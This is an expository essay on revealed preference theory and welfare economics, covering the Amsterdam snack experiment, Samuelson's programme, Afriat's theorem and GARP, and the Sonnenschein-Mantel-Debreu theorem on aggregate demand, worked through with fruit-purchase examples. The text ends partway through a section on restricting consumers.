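# Rationalizability and Behavioral Welfare Economics: What Choices Can and Cannot Reveal About Values

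## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Revealed preference theory is the study of what people's choices imply about their preferences. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it with a 1938 paper, and economists still use it to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a change in prices or policy leaves them better off. Behavioral welfare economics is a younger field concerned with how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent or mistaken. Both fields depend on inferring that a person wanted what she chose, and often on the further inference that it was good for her.

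### An apple or a candy bar

Suppose an office worker is asked to pick a free snack for an afternoon next week, and picks an apple over a candy bar. When the afternoon comes, the worker is offered the same choice and takes the candy bar. Most people who saw only the second choice would conclude that the worker likes candy better and is happier with it.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran almost exactly this experiment on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to be delivered in a week, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy (chocolate bars, crisps, nuts). A week later they returned with the whole selection and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked what the person wanted now. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had chosen, but the experimenters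 told them they could have anything.

Ninety-nine participants, about half, had asked for fruit, but roughly 70 of them took an unhealthy snack when it was time for the snack. Of the 101 who had asked for an unhealthy snack, about five changed to fruit. Appetite also affected the advance choices. Fruit was the choice of 74% of people who chose just after lunch for a snack just after lunch, compared with 22% of those who chose late in the afternoon for a late-afternoon snack.

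Which snack was better for the people who switched? One answer is that the week-ahead choice was the considered one and that closeness distorted the later one. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate how this could work with a simple model in which a person counts everything that isn't immediate at a fraction β of its value. Let β be one half. Let the healthy snack yield 25 units of benefit in the period when the person eats it and 200 in the next, and let the unhealthy one yield 100 in each. For a snack to eat now, the scores are:

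- healthy: 25 + ½ × 200 = 125
- unhealthy: 100 + ½ × 100 = 150

For a snack one period away, the person halves everything:

- healthy: ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5
- unhealthy: ½ × (100 + 100) = 100

The same person, with the same β, plans to eat fruit and then eats chocolate. The fruit has the larger undiscounted total, but that does not show that choosing the chocolate is a mistake. Perhaps the person halves the value of later benefits simply because they care more about the present.

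One could also side with the later choice, because the worker then knows how hungry he or she is instead of having to guess a week ahead. Read and van Leeuwen found that people guess badly, letting their current hunger influence what they order for a week later. But they doubt that this explains the switching, because people who were equally hungry on both occasions switched too. They compare those people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how strong the craving is.

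*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) uses the same two snacks to describe a less obvious possibility. A person may be happiest eating an apple with no candy in sight but, once candy is on offer, be happier eating it than resisting it. Taking the candy is then the right choice when both snacks are available, but the person would have been better off if offered only the apple.

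### Preference, utility and the other terms

A preference is a ranking of options, and a person prefers whichever option ranks higher. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant 2008) distinguishes two kinds of preferences that are easily confused. Mental preferences are a person's attitudes toward options, including those the person will never get to choose between, such as the seasons. Behavioral preferences are whatever ranking would reproduce the person's choices. Much of the debate among economists since then has been about whether the two coincide.

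A utility function turns a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred options. In modern economics the numbers are usually ordinal, meaning only their order matters. If a worker ranks candy above apple, we can represent that ranking by assigning 2 to candy and 1 to apple, or 1,000 to candy and 3 to apple. Neither pair shows how much better candy is or how the worker feels while eating it.

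A menu is the set of options available when a person chooses. Choice data record each menu and what the person took from it. Rationalizing choice data means finding a utility function under which every observed choice was the best option on its menu. (Game theorists use "rationalizable" for something else.) Some choice data cannot be rationalized. Suppose a worker takes the apple from a tray of apple, banana and candy, but takes the candy when the tray holds only the apple and the candy. If the worker is never indifferent between snacks, the first choice implies that the apple ranks above the candy and the second implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both choices.

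The Amsterdam choices seem to conflict in the same way, but an economist can remove the conflict by redescribing the options. "An apple next week" and "an apple now" may count as different goods, just as an umbrella in the rain differs from an umbrella in the sun, so a person may rank them differently without contradiction. Whether a set of choices can be rationalized therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes the options.

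A quantity is identified when the data and assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. If a worker who chooses by preference takes candy from a tray of apple, banana and candy, we learn that the worker ranks candy first. The order of apple and banana remains unidentified until the worker chooses from a tray with only those two.

Welfare means how well off a person is. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to judge it by satisfied preferences, pleasure, or something else. A mistake is a choice that does not serve the chooser's own welfare or aims. The economist Douglas Bernheim gives a clear example in a 2016 paper on behavioral welfare economics. Norma, his imaginary consumer, likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses between two closed boxes and takes the yellow one because she remembers bananas in it. It actually holds pears, and the red box holds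 apples. We can say that Norma took the wrong box without questioning her taste in fruit.

Few cases are that clear, since an observer seldom knows a person's tastes beforehand. Bernheim points out that common definitions of a mistake are circular, because economists recognize mistakes by their conflict with a person's true preferences but infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

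### Samuelson's programme of 1938

The founders of modern demand theory in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, thought of utility as pleasure that a consumer feels. By the early twentieth century this view had drawn heavy criticism because nobody could observe such a quantity. *The Road to Rationalization*, by the economist D. Wade Hands, describes how economists responded in the 1930s. They kept the idea that consumers maximize utility but reduced utility to a ranking, which had no tie to feelings and didn't measure how much better one option was than another. They worked instead with indifference curves. Each curve joins the bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good, and its slope gives the rate at which the consumer would trade one good for another.

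Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, turned the reformers' argument against them. If economists cannot learn by introspection how utility behaves, they cannot learn how those slopes behave that way either. The usual assumptions about the slopes lead to plausible demand curves, but if that is the only reason to believe the assumptions, using them to explain demand is circular. Wong (2006), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts an earlier version of this worry. Irving Fisher had tried in 1892 to keep psychology out of economics by assuming only that each individual acts as he desires, and a critic later replied that this amounts to "each individual acts as he acts".

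Samuelson avoided this problem by starting with purchases. An observer can see the prices, the consumer's budget and the bundle bought, and can work out which other bundles the consumer could have afforded. He then assumed one kind of consistency. If a consumer buys bundle A when a different bundle B is affordable, the consumer will not buy B on another occasion when A is affordable. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Unlike the claim that "each individual acts as he desires", it refers to no inner states, and a pair of purchases can contradict it. Samuelson believed that he was "dropping off the last vestiges of utility analysis".

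Samuelson later described the aim differently. In 1948 he presented the theory as a method for drawing a consumer's indifference curves from market behavior. In 1950, after Hendrik Houthakker had shown that a stronger consistency condition is equivalent to maximizing ordinal utility, Samuelson described the goal as finding everything that utility theory implies about observable demand. Wong argues that these aims are incompatible, because a theory meant to do without preferences cannot also be used to measure them.

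Historians do not all accept that picture. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) reviews what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student between 1936 and 1940 and concludes that he first explored contrasting approaches, then settled on ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. On this view, the young Samuelson was never a committed opponent of utility. Both accounts could fit the dates, because the famous paper came out in February 1938, before Moscati thinks Samuelson's position had settled. The paper's language is still hostile to utility, and it shaped how later economists understood the project.

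The change of aim mattered because an economist who uses choices to measure preferences can ask whether people got what they preferred. Using choices in place of preferences is enough to forecast demand, but it gives the economist no reason to ask that question.

### How choice became a measure of welfare

The two projects have become so mixed up that a popular biography, Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, describes Samuelson's goal in 1938 as telling from a consumer's choices whether he or she was better off after a change in prices. Wong's account, which cites Samuelson's own pages, describes a narrower goal, a theory of demand free of unobservable concepts. Wong's account is the better guide to the 1938 paper, but the biography is closer to what economists later did with the theory.

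Economists had used pleasure-based utility both to explain purchases and to judge whether people were well off. When they gave up on measuring pleasure, they still had to advise on taxes, tariffs and public works, so they needed another measure of well-being. They turned to choices, which were observable and plentiful. The economists Dalton and Ghosal describe the resulting assumption of standard normative economics, which is that the preferences inferred from a person's choices are identical to those that represent the person's best interests.

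Bernheim lists the assumptions this approach requires: people are the best judges of their own well-being, their judgments come from coherent and stable preferences, and they choose by those preferences with the intention of benefiting themselves. If these assumptions hold, economists can replace a hard question about value with an easier one about behavior. For example, if a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, the economist only needs to find out which lunch she would choose, not decide which is better for her.

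This approach has a moral justification as well as being convenient. Bernheim traces that justification partly to classical liberalism, which holds that people's own views of their lives should carry the most weight because the lives are theirs, and partly to the privacy of experience, since Norma knows how a salad makes her feel and an official can only guess. Anyone who proposes to overrule her choices has to explain whose judgment should replace hers, and on what evidence.

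The Amsterdam experiment shows that deferring to the worker's judgment gives no answer when the worker judged one way a week ago and the other way today. Bernheim himself drops the assumption that preferences are coherent and stable. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when something forces them to, and that the weights vary with the circumstances. If he is right, the worker may have no settled ranking of apple and candy for the choices to reveal.

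### Three questions about any record of choices

The inference "she chose it, so it was better for her" conflates three questions: whether any utility function fits the data, whether only one does, and whether that one measures her welfare.

Whether any preferences fit a record of purchases depends on which preferences the analyst allows. Alan G. Isaac points out in lecture notes from 2008 that if a consumer may be indifferent among all bundles, every record fits, because whatever the consumer bought was as good as anything else. The claim that people maximize utility then rules out nothing. To make the claim testable, economists add an assumption, typically that some slightly different bundle would always be better. For purchases from a budget, the test is then the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids any cycle of revealed preference that contains a strict step.

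In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) makes the more radical objection that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest might take an apple when the bowl holds two but leave the last one. Judged by the choices alone, the guest seems inconsistent, preferring an apple to no apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. The choices are consistent if the guest wants an apple but considers it rude to take the last one.

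Consistent choices can still fit more than one preference ranking. The numbers in an ordinal utility function are never unique, so choices can at most identify a ranking, and that ranking may be of something the observer didn't expect. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks the top one. An observer infers that the person prefers candidate A to candidate B, but the person never read the files and likes whatever is on top. Both rankings fit the choice, though observing another choice with the order reversed would distinguish them.

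In other cases, the available choices cannot settle what people want. Suppose two friends each want to be wherever the other is, and both would rather meet at the café than at the station. Each friend's choice of where to go, given where the other is going, shows only a wish to meet. The comparison that matters for their welfare is between meeting at the café and meeting at the station, but neither friend ever makes that choice, because neither controls where the other goes.

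Even if exactly one ranking fits a person's choices, it could still be the wrong guide to their welfare. Rubinstein and Salant give a deliberately extreme example of a person with clear desires, whose happiness an ideal instrument could measure, but who always chooses the option that makes them least happy because of some fault or bad rule of thumb. These choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist could rationalize all of them, but the resulting ranking would be the reverse of the person's true one. Consistency is evidence of some systematic process behind the choices, but inferring that the person is pursuing their own good requires a further assumption.

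A machine that learns values by watching people has to answer the same questions, because it also starts from a record of actions and tries to describe numerically what those actions were meant to achieve. If it assumes that every action succeeded, then after watching someone who consistently defeats their own aims, it will learn to make that person miserable. If it allows for error, it has to assume something about which actions were errors, and a theorem published in 2018 shows that behavior alone cannot supply that assumption.

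## Afriat's theorem and what utility maximization rules out (1938–1982)

Between 1938 and 1982 economists worked out exactly which records of purchases a utility function can fit. They began with Samuelson's weak axiom, which compares purchases two at a time.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost €1 and bananas €2, and a shopper spends €5 on one apple and two bananas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends €5 on two apples and one banana. On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket for €4 and another apple with the remaining euro. If more fruit is better, Monday's basket must rank strictly above Tuesday's. But on Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's basket for €4, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket must rank strictly above Monday's, which means no single ranking fits both purchases.

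### From pairs to cycles

Checking every pair of purchases is not enough. Imagine another shopper, who has €2 a day and buys one piece of fruit on each of three days:

| Day | Apple | Banana | Pear | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €2 | €1 | €3 | apple |
| Tuesday | €3 | €2 | €1 | banana |
| Wednesday | €1 | €3 | €2 | pear |

The shopper chooses the apple over a cheaper banana, the banana over a cheaper pear, and the pear over a cheaper apple. The apple therefore ranks above the banana, the banana above the pear, and the pear above the apple, but no two days contradict each other. Tuesday's purchase would contradict Monday's only if the shopper could have afforded the apple on Tuesday, and at €3 it was too expensive.

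The strong axiom, which Houthakker proposed in 1950, rules out such cycles of any length. The example needs three kinds of fruit because the weak axiom already implies the strong one when there are only two goods, as Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock point out in *Transitivity of preferences*. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) suggest that people who satisfy the weak axiom without maximizing utility can be understood as comparing each pair of baskets using a utility function specific to that pair. The usual methods for working out what is better for a consumer may then reveal too little.

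The weak and strong axioms are too strict about ties. Suppose apples and bananas each cost €1, and a shopper buys four apples one week and four bananas the next. Each basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the purchases violate both axioms. But someone who likes the two baskets equally might well shop this way. According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), the strong axiom is the right test for a narrower theory, in which each budget has a single best basket.

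GARP, the generalized axiom, allows ties. Write xₜ for the basket a consumer bought on occasion t, pₜ for the prices that day, and pₜ·x for what a basket x would have cost at those prices. Then:

- xₜ is revealed preferred to x if pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that x cost no more than the basket the consumer bought.
- xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to x if pₜ·x < pₜ·xₜ, meaning that x cost less.

A record satisfies GARP if no cycle of revealed preference contains a strict step. The two earlier shoppers fail this test. The person with four apples and four bananas passes because both steps in the cycle are ties.

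### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could observe a consumer's whole demand function, which gives what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real data contain only a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat asked what one can conclude from such a list.

It is easy to see that utility maximizers satisfy GARP if more is better for them. Each step of revealed preference leads to a basket with the same utility or less, and a strict step leads to one with less. Going round a cycle with a strict step would bring us back to the starting basket with less utility than it had at the start. Afriat showed that the converse also holds, so a finite record that satisfies GARP always fits some utility function. In the version that Dziewulski and his coauthors give, the following four statements about a finite record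 are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the record. (A preference is locally non-satiated if there is always a better basket arbitrarily close to any given one.)
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

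A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is never below the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For example, half of one basket plus half of another must have at least the average utility of the two.

The conditions in statement 3 are the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, interpret uₜ as the utility of the basket bought on occasion t and λₜ as the utility of one more euro to spend on that occasion. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at the prices of occasion t. The utility of basket s can therefore exceed that of basket t by at most this extra cost times λₜ. If basket s was cheaper, its utility must be lower by at least the saving times λₜ.

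We can apply this to the shopper who bought more of whichever fruit was dearer. Let occasion 1 be Monday and occasion 2 Tuesday. Each day the other basket was €1 cheaper, so the inequalities are:

- u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁
- u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The theorem assumes that goods are divisible. If they come only in whole units, a consumer may have money left over that buys nothing useful, and a utility maximizer can then violate GARP. Dziewulski and his coauthors note that this problem goes away if the consumer can also buy at least one divisible good, even one the economist doesn't observe.

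### Building a utility function from purchases

Once we have numbers that satisfy the inequalities, a utility function follows directly. Each purchase t defines a linear function of the basket x, namely uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). The utility of x is the smallest of the values that these functions give:

U(x) = min over t of { uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) }

Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, show in two steps that this works. At the basket xₜ, the piece for purchase t equals uₜ, and by the Afriat inequalities no other piece is lower, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. For any other basket x that was affordable on occasion t, pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so the piece for t is at most uₜ. Since U(x) is the minimum of the pieces, it is also at most uₜ, and the consumer could not have done better than xₜ.

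Now take a shopper who faces the same prices as the inconsistent one but buys three apples and one banana on Monday, then one apple and three bananas on Tuesday. Each basket costs €5 on the day of purchase, and the other would have cost €7. Neither is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP holds. Set both us to 0 and both λs to 1, and write a for the number of apples and b for the number of bananas. The construction gives

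U = min{ a + 2b − 5, 2a + b − 5 }.

Both baskets have utility 0, and nothing the shopper could afford on either day has more. But we could just as well have set u₁ to 1, which gives

U = min{ a + 2b − 4, 2a + b − 5 }.

Now Monday's basket has utility 1 and Tuesday's has utility 0. Setting u₂ rather than u₁ to 1 reverses the ranking. All three functions fit the two purchases perfectly.

Fostel and her coauthors warn against reading too much into the constructed function because, when no basket in a record is revealed preferred to any other, the inequalities have solutions that rank the baskets in any order. With ten such purchases, all 3,628,800 possible strict rankings fit the record.

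Other records narrow the ranking down. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, work through a consumer who makes three purchases. With apples and bananas as the goods, they are:

- four apples and one banana, when apples cost €1 and bananas €2
- two apples and two bananas, when both cost €2
- two apples and one banana, when apples cost €2 and bananas €1

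After multiplying their numbers by eight to remove the fractions, the utilities are 6, 4 and 0, the λs are 1, 2 and 4, and the utility function is

U = min{ a + 2b, 4a + 4b − 12, 8a + 4b − 20 }.

The smallest basket has to come last if more is better. The consumer chose four apples and one banana when two of each also cost €6, so the chosen basket must be at least as good. The gap between their utilities of 6 and 4 does not measure anything, because giving both baskets a utility of 4 also satisfies the inequalities, with suitable λs.

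The harder part of the theorem is to show that GARP guarantees a solution. Fostel and her coauthors give a short argument for records without ties. At least one basket is not revealed preferred to any other, because otherwise we could keep moving from each basket to one ranked below it until we completed a cycle, which GARP rules out. We set that basket aside and solve the inequalities for the rest. Then we put it back with a utility low enough to satisfy the limits from the other purchases and a λ large enough to satisfy its own inequalities. Such a λ always exists because every other basket would have cost more at its prices. We can build up the whole record this way, one purchase at a time.

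The argument fails when there are ties, since raising λ has no effect when the extra cost is zero. Afriat's original proof had this gap. Erwin Diewert and Hal Varian later gave correct proofs for the general case.

### Varian makes the test practical

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, used Afriat's result to show how to test purchases for consistency, recover preferences from them and forecast demand, all without assuming a particular formula for demand. An economist who tests utility theory by assuming such a formula may reject the theory only because the formula is wrong. Varian also gave the name GARP to the condition Afriat had called cyclical consistency.

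Testing GARP by examining every possible cycle soon becomes impractical, since even twenty purchases have more than 300 quadrillion possible cycles. Diewert had proposed in 1973 looking for a solution to the Afriat inequalities by linear programming, a general technique for problems with linear constraints, but this still required heavy computation. The number of steps in Varian's method grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so twenty purchases require on the order of 8,000 steps.

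The analyst first draws up a table with a row and a column for every purchase, and marks each case in which one basket is directly revealed preferred to another. Wherever marks link A to B and B to C, the analyst then adds a mark from A to C to record the indirect preference. Finally, the analyst checks whether, in any marked pair, the higher-ranked basket was strictly cheaper than the lower-ranked one when the consumer bought the lower-ranked one. If so, the record violates GARP.

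In the three-day example, the apple is directly revealed preferred to the banana and the banana to the pear, so the analyst adds a mark from the apple to the pear. On Wednesday the shopper paid €2 for the pear when the apple cost €1, so the record fails. The test shows only whether a record passes, and economists have developed efficiency indices to measure how far a failing record is from passing.

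Recovering preferences means finding the comparisons on which all the fitting utility functions agree. For the shopper who passed, every fitting function that increases with the amount of fruit ranks three apples and one banana above two bananas, because two bananas would have cost only €4 on Monday. The purchases don't determine how the shopper ranks the two baskets they bought.

### When anything can be rationalized

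Economists and their critics sometimes say that utility theory can explain any behavior. As Isaac pointed out, this is true if the consumer may be indifferent among all baskets, because a constant utility function then fits every record. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, mentions another trivial solution, which assigns utility 1 to every basket the consumer ever bought and 0 to all others. He excludes both by requiring that any basket strictly cheaper than the one bought have strictly lower utility. The usual assumption that more is better has the same effect.

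The constant function also works only because the economist sees a single choice from each budget. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) contrasts Afriat's theorem with Marcel Richter's 1966 theorem, in which the economist knows every option a person would be willing to choose from a menu. Someone with constant utility would be willing to choose any option, so constant utility does not fit a person who would refuse even one.

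Even if we assume that more is better, some records would pass the test whatever the consumer bought. Suppose prices stay the same while a shopper spends more each week. The shopper could never have afforded a later basket in an earlier week, so no cycle can arise. The test can fail only if two budgets overlap and each includes some baskets that the other does not, as with the Monday and Tuesday shoppers.

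Another way to make any choices consistent is to redescribe the options, as with the Amsterdam snacks. Besides the guest who won't take the last apple, Sen describes a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. This person takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice if the host adds a large one. The first choice implies that small ranks above medium, and the second implies the reverse, so no strict ranking of the slices fits both choices.

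Such choices violate contraction consistency, the principle that removing an option the person didn't choose should not change the choice. One can reply that the description of the options left out something the person cares about, such as not looking greedy. If taking a slice when it is the largest counts as a different option from taking the same slice when a larger one is on the plate, the choices no longer violate the principle.

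But the same reply can excuse any choice. If the description of an option includes the entire menu, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Assuming that more is better does not solve this problem. The inconsistent fruit shopper could have had the utility function a + 2b on Monday and 2a + b on Tuesday. Both functions increase with every piece of fruit, and each day's basket has a utility of 5, the highest that €5 could buy that day.

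Utility maximization therefore has empirical content only if the analyst decides beforehand which differences in context make an option a different one. A modest redescription can still be testable. If the guest's only rule is not to take the last apple, we should see the guest take one from a bowl of three and from a bowl of four. Taking an apple from one and not the other would count against the explanation. If the analyst holds the goods fixed and assumes that more is better, the fruit shopper's two purchases are enough to reject utility maximization. (Whether a person whose utility depends on the menu would be better off with a different menu is a separate problem, which Kőszegi and Rabin took up later.)

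### What purchases leave open

Statement 4 of Afriat's theorem assumes much more about preferences than statement 1, but the two fit exactly the same records. Concavity therefore adds no testable restriction when a consumer faces fixed prices and the record is finite.

Samuelson had noticed part of the reason by 1950. Indifference curves might bend the wrong way in places, so that the consumer likes a mixture less than either extreme. But a consumer with a straight budget line would never buy at such a point, so Samuelson described these points as "shrouded in eternal darkness". Polisson and Renou explain that a concave function can fit a finite record because only the order of the utilities matters, so we can adjust the gaps between them until the function passes through every observed basket.

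This freedom depends on the kind of choice. Expected utility theory, which concerns choices among gambles, constrains the utility function more tightly than order alone does. In that theory, concavity means risk aversion and can be tested. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that even for ordinary goods, data from budgets that are not straight lines can test quasiconcavity, a weaker property that requires a mixture of two baskets to be at least as good as the worse of the two.

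Purchases cannot test whether a shopper's utility function is concave, but assuming that it is can still change what an economist infers from them. The shopper who passed the test could not afford two apples and two bananas, which cost €6 on both days. That basket is halfway between the two that the shopper bought, so under any concave utility function it is at least as good as the worse of them. But someone who dislikes variety could rank it below both and still have made the same two purchases.

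In a 2015 article, Reny extended Afriat's result to infinite records, including complete demand functions. GARP remains necessary and sufficient for a utility function to fit. So if a demand function is inconsistent with utility maximization, some finite set of purchases is enough to show it. The fitting function can always be strictly increasing and quasiconcave, but for some infinite records no concave function fits.

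But even a record of purchases from every possible budget may not identify the consumer's ranking. Suppose two shoppers buy a apples and b bananas. The first has utility a + b and cares only about the total amount of fruit, while the second has utility a² + b² and dislikes mixing the two. Both spend everything on whichever fruit is cheaper. If the prices are equal, the second shopper buys only one kind, and the first may do the same. Their purchases can therefore match at every combination of prices and income. Yet given a choice between four apples and a basket of two apples and three bananas, the first shopper would take the mixed basket and the second would take the four apples.

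## Aggregate demand and the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem (1972–1996)

Afriat's theorem is about a single consumer, but economists often know only the total demand in a market. In the early 1970s, they found that utility maximization by each person restricts total demand very little.

### Excess demand

The theorem concerns an exchange economy, in which people trade goods they own but produce nothing. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want to consume at the current prices p minus the amount they own, so it is negative for a seller. Adding up everyone's excess demands gives the market's excess demand z(p), a list with one entry for each good. The market is in equilibrium at prices where every entry is zero.

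If people always want more and spend all they have, z must have two properties:

- Walras' law: p·z(p) = 0. Each person's purchases cost exactly what the person's sales bring in, so the values of all the excess demands add up to zero. A shortage of one good always comes with a surplus of another.
- Homogeneity: z(kp) = z(p) for any positive number k. Doubling every price also doubles the value of what people own, so nobody's options change.

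Hugo Sonnenschein asked in 1972 and 1973 whether utility maximization implies anything more about market demand. He suspected not, and gave the first arguments. *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) credits Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu with settling the case of excess demand in 1974, when both confirmed his suspicion.

### Two people and three equilibria

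*Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) describes an economy that behaves oddly even though it has only two people and two goods. We can take the goods to be apples and bananas. Each person owns 10 of each. Eating x pieces of one kind of fruit is worth u(x) = x − x²/30, so each extra piece adds less than the one before, and pieces beyond the 15th are no use. The banana lover gives bananas a weight of 0.9 and apples 0.1, and the apple lover does the reverse.

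If a banana costs one apple, the banana lover ends up with 14 bananas and 6 apples, the apple lover has 14 apples and 6 bananas, and both markets clear. This is what happens at other prices:

| Price of a banana, in apples | Bananas the two want (they own 20) |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 20.83 |
| ½ | 19.21 |
| 1 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 20.40 |
| 4 | 19.79 |

Demand falls, rises and falls again as bananas get dearer. It equals 20 at three prices: about 0.31 apples, exactly 1 and about 3.25.

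The rise in the middle comes from the apple lover, who sells bananas and gets richer when their price rises. With 14 apples, the apple lover has little use for more and keeps more of the bananas instead of selling them. When the price goes from 1 to 2, the apple lover's consumption of bananas rises from 6 to 7.7, while the banana lover's falls only from 14 to 12.7. Toda and Walsh regard such income effects as the main obstacle to proving that an economy has a single equilibrium.

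Suppose the price of a banana rises whenever there is a shortage and falls whenever there is a surplus, a process economists call tâtonnement. If the price starts slightly above the symmetric equilibrium of one apple, there is a shortage of bananas, and the price keeps rising until it reaches 3.25 apples. If it starts slightly below, there is a surplus, and the price falls to 0.31 apples.

The pair also doesn't behave like one consumer. At a price of 1, they want 20 of each fruit, worth 40 apples. At a price of 2, they want about 19.2 apples and 20.4 bananas, which would have been worth only 39.6 apples at a price of 1. So the first total is strictly revealed preferred to the second. But at a price of 2, both totals are worth 60 apples, so the second is also revealed preferred to the first. The pair therefore violates GARP, even though each person satisfies it.

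### What Debreu proved

Debreu considered continuous functions that satisfy Walras' law and assign an amount of each good to every list of positive prices, scaled to add up to 1. He showed that for any such function and any ε > 0, some exchange economy has exactly that excess demand wherever every price is at least ε. The economy needs only as many consumers as there are goods, and they can all have continuous, convex preferences and always want more.

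With two goods, we can see why this works. Suppose we want the excess demand for bananas to be f(p), where p is the price of a banana in apples, and f can wiggle between −1 and 1 as often as we like while p goes from ¼ to 4. One person starts with 20 bananas and always spends half of their wealth on each fruit, so they sell 10 bananas at every price. Another person starts with 50 apples and buys 10 + f(p) bananas. The excess demand for bananas is then f(p).

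An apple owner who buys 10 + f(p) bananas can be maximizing utility, however strangely f behaves, because these choices never form a revealed-preference cycle. At the lower of any two prices, the owner could have afforded the basket chosen at the higher price and had apples left over. At the higher price, the owner could not have afforded the basket chosen at the lower price. The basket bought at the lower price is therefore always revealed preferred to the one bought at the higher price, and never the reverse.

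With more goods, the construction needs one extra step. Castro and Gothen (2025), in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number*, start with one consumer per good, who owns only that good and spends a fixed share of wealth on each good. They then multiply each consumer's trades by a positive number that can vary with prices. A consumer can afford a trade at other prices if its net cost at those prices is zero or less, and multiplying the trade by a positive number doesn't change whether this holds. The rescaled trades therefore reveal the same preferences as the originals and still satisfy the strong axiom. Since each consumer sells a different good, we can choose the multiples at each list of prices so that the trades add up to the required total.

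This freedom does not extend to prices near zero. If apples become almost worthless, 50 of them will no longer buy 10 bananas. Castro and Gothen show that when one price approaches zero and the others stay fixed, excess demand for that good must grow without limit, while excess demand for every other good stays bounded. A function that violates this cannot be an economy's excess demand across the full range of positive prices. They also find that economies with infinitely many equilibria are exceptional, at least within the classes of economies they study, though an economy with finitely many equilibria can still have more than one.

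### What economists had hoped for

General equilibrium theorists wanted to show that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, that it has only one, and that prices move towards it. They had proved existence by the 1950s. Uniqueness mattered because an economist predicting how a tax will affect prices needs to know which equilibrium the economy will reach. Stability mattered because an equilibrium is a poor forecast if prices move away from it.

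Herbert Scarf had already constructed an economy in which tâtonnement fails to reach equilibrium, but his example did not show whether such failures were rare. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, argues that the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem ended the search for reasonable conditions that would guarantee stability. Excess demand determines how prices move in tâtonnement, so if it can have almost any shape, prices can follow almost any path.

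The theorem also cast doubt on the theory's empirical content. In 1977 Andreu Mas-Colell showed that for any closed and bounded set of positive relative prices, some economy of utility maximizers has exactly those prices as its equilibria. Observations of prices alone can therefore never refute the theory. Kenneth Arrow concluded that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications".

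*Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) goes further and presents the theorem as the endpoint of the attempt to show that markets are stable and necessarily maximize social welfare. The welfare part of this claim needs qualifying, because all three equilibria in the fruit economy are efficient, meaning that no redistribution of the fruit would help one person without hurting the other. The theorem doesn't change the fact that efficiency alone cannot show that an outcome is best for society.

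It is a more serious problem for the representative consumer, an imaginary person whose choices stand in for everyone's. If such a person existed, economists could predict demand and judge policies by studying one set of preferences. But the fruit economy has no such person, and total consumption is too crude a guide to welfare there anyway. The two people together consume 20 apples and 20 bananas in each of the three equilibria, so a consumer who cared only about the total would be indifferent among them. The apple lover would still prefer some equilibria to others, because bananas sell for more than ten times as much in one as in another.

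A representative consumer does exist under strong assumptions. One set of them, which Brown attributes to Eisenberg, has two parts:

1. Everyone's preferences are homothetic, meaning that a richer person buys the same mix of goods as before, only more of it.
2. Each person's share of total income is the same whatever the prices.

Mantel showed in 1976 that homothetic preferences alone still allow almost any excess demand. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that fixed income shares alone also allow this, even if everyone has the same preferences, as long as their incomes differ.

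### Restricting the consumers

The theorem lets us choose the consumers freely, and the proof uses odd ones. The apple owner might buy 9 bananas at one price, 11 at a slightly higher price, and 9 again at a price just above that. One response is to ask which economies remain if we rule out such consumers.

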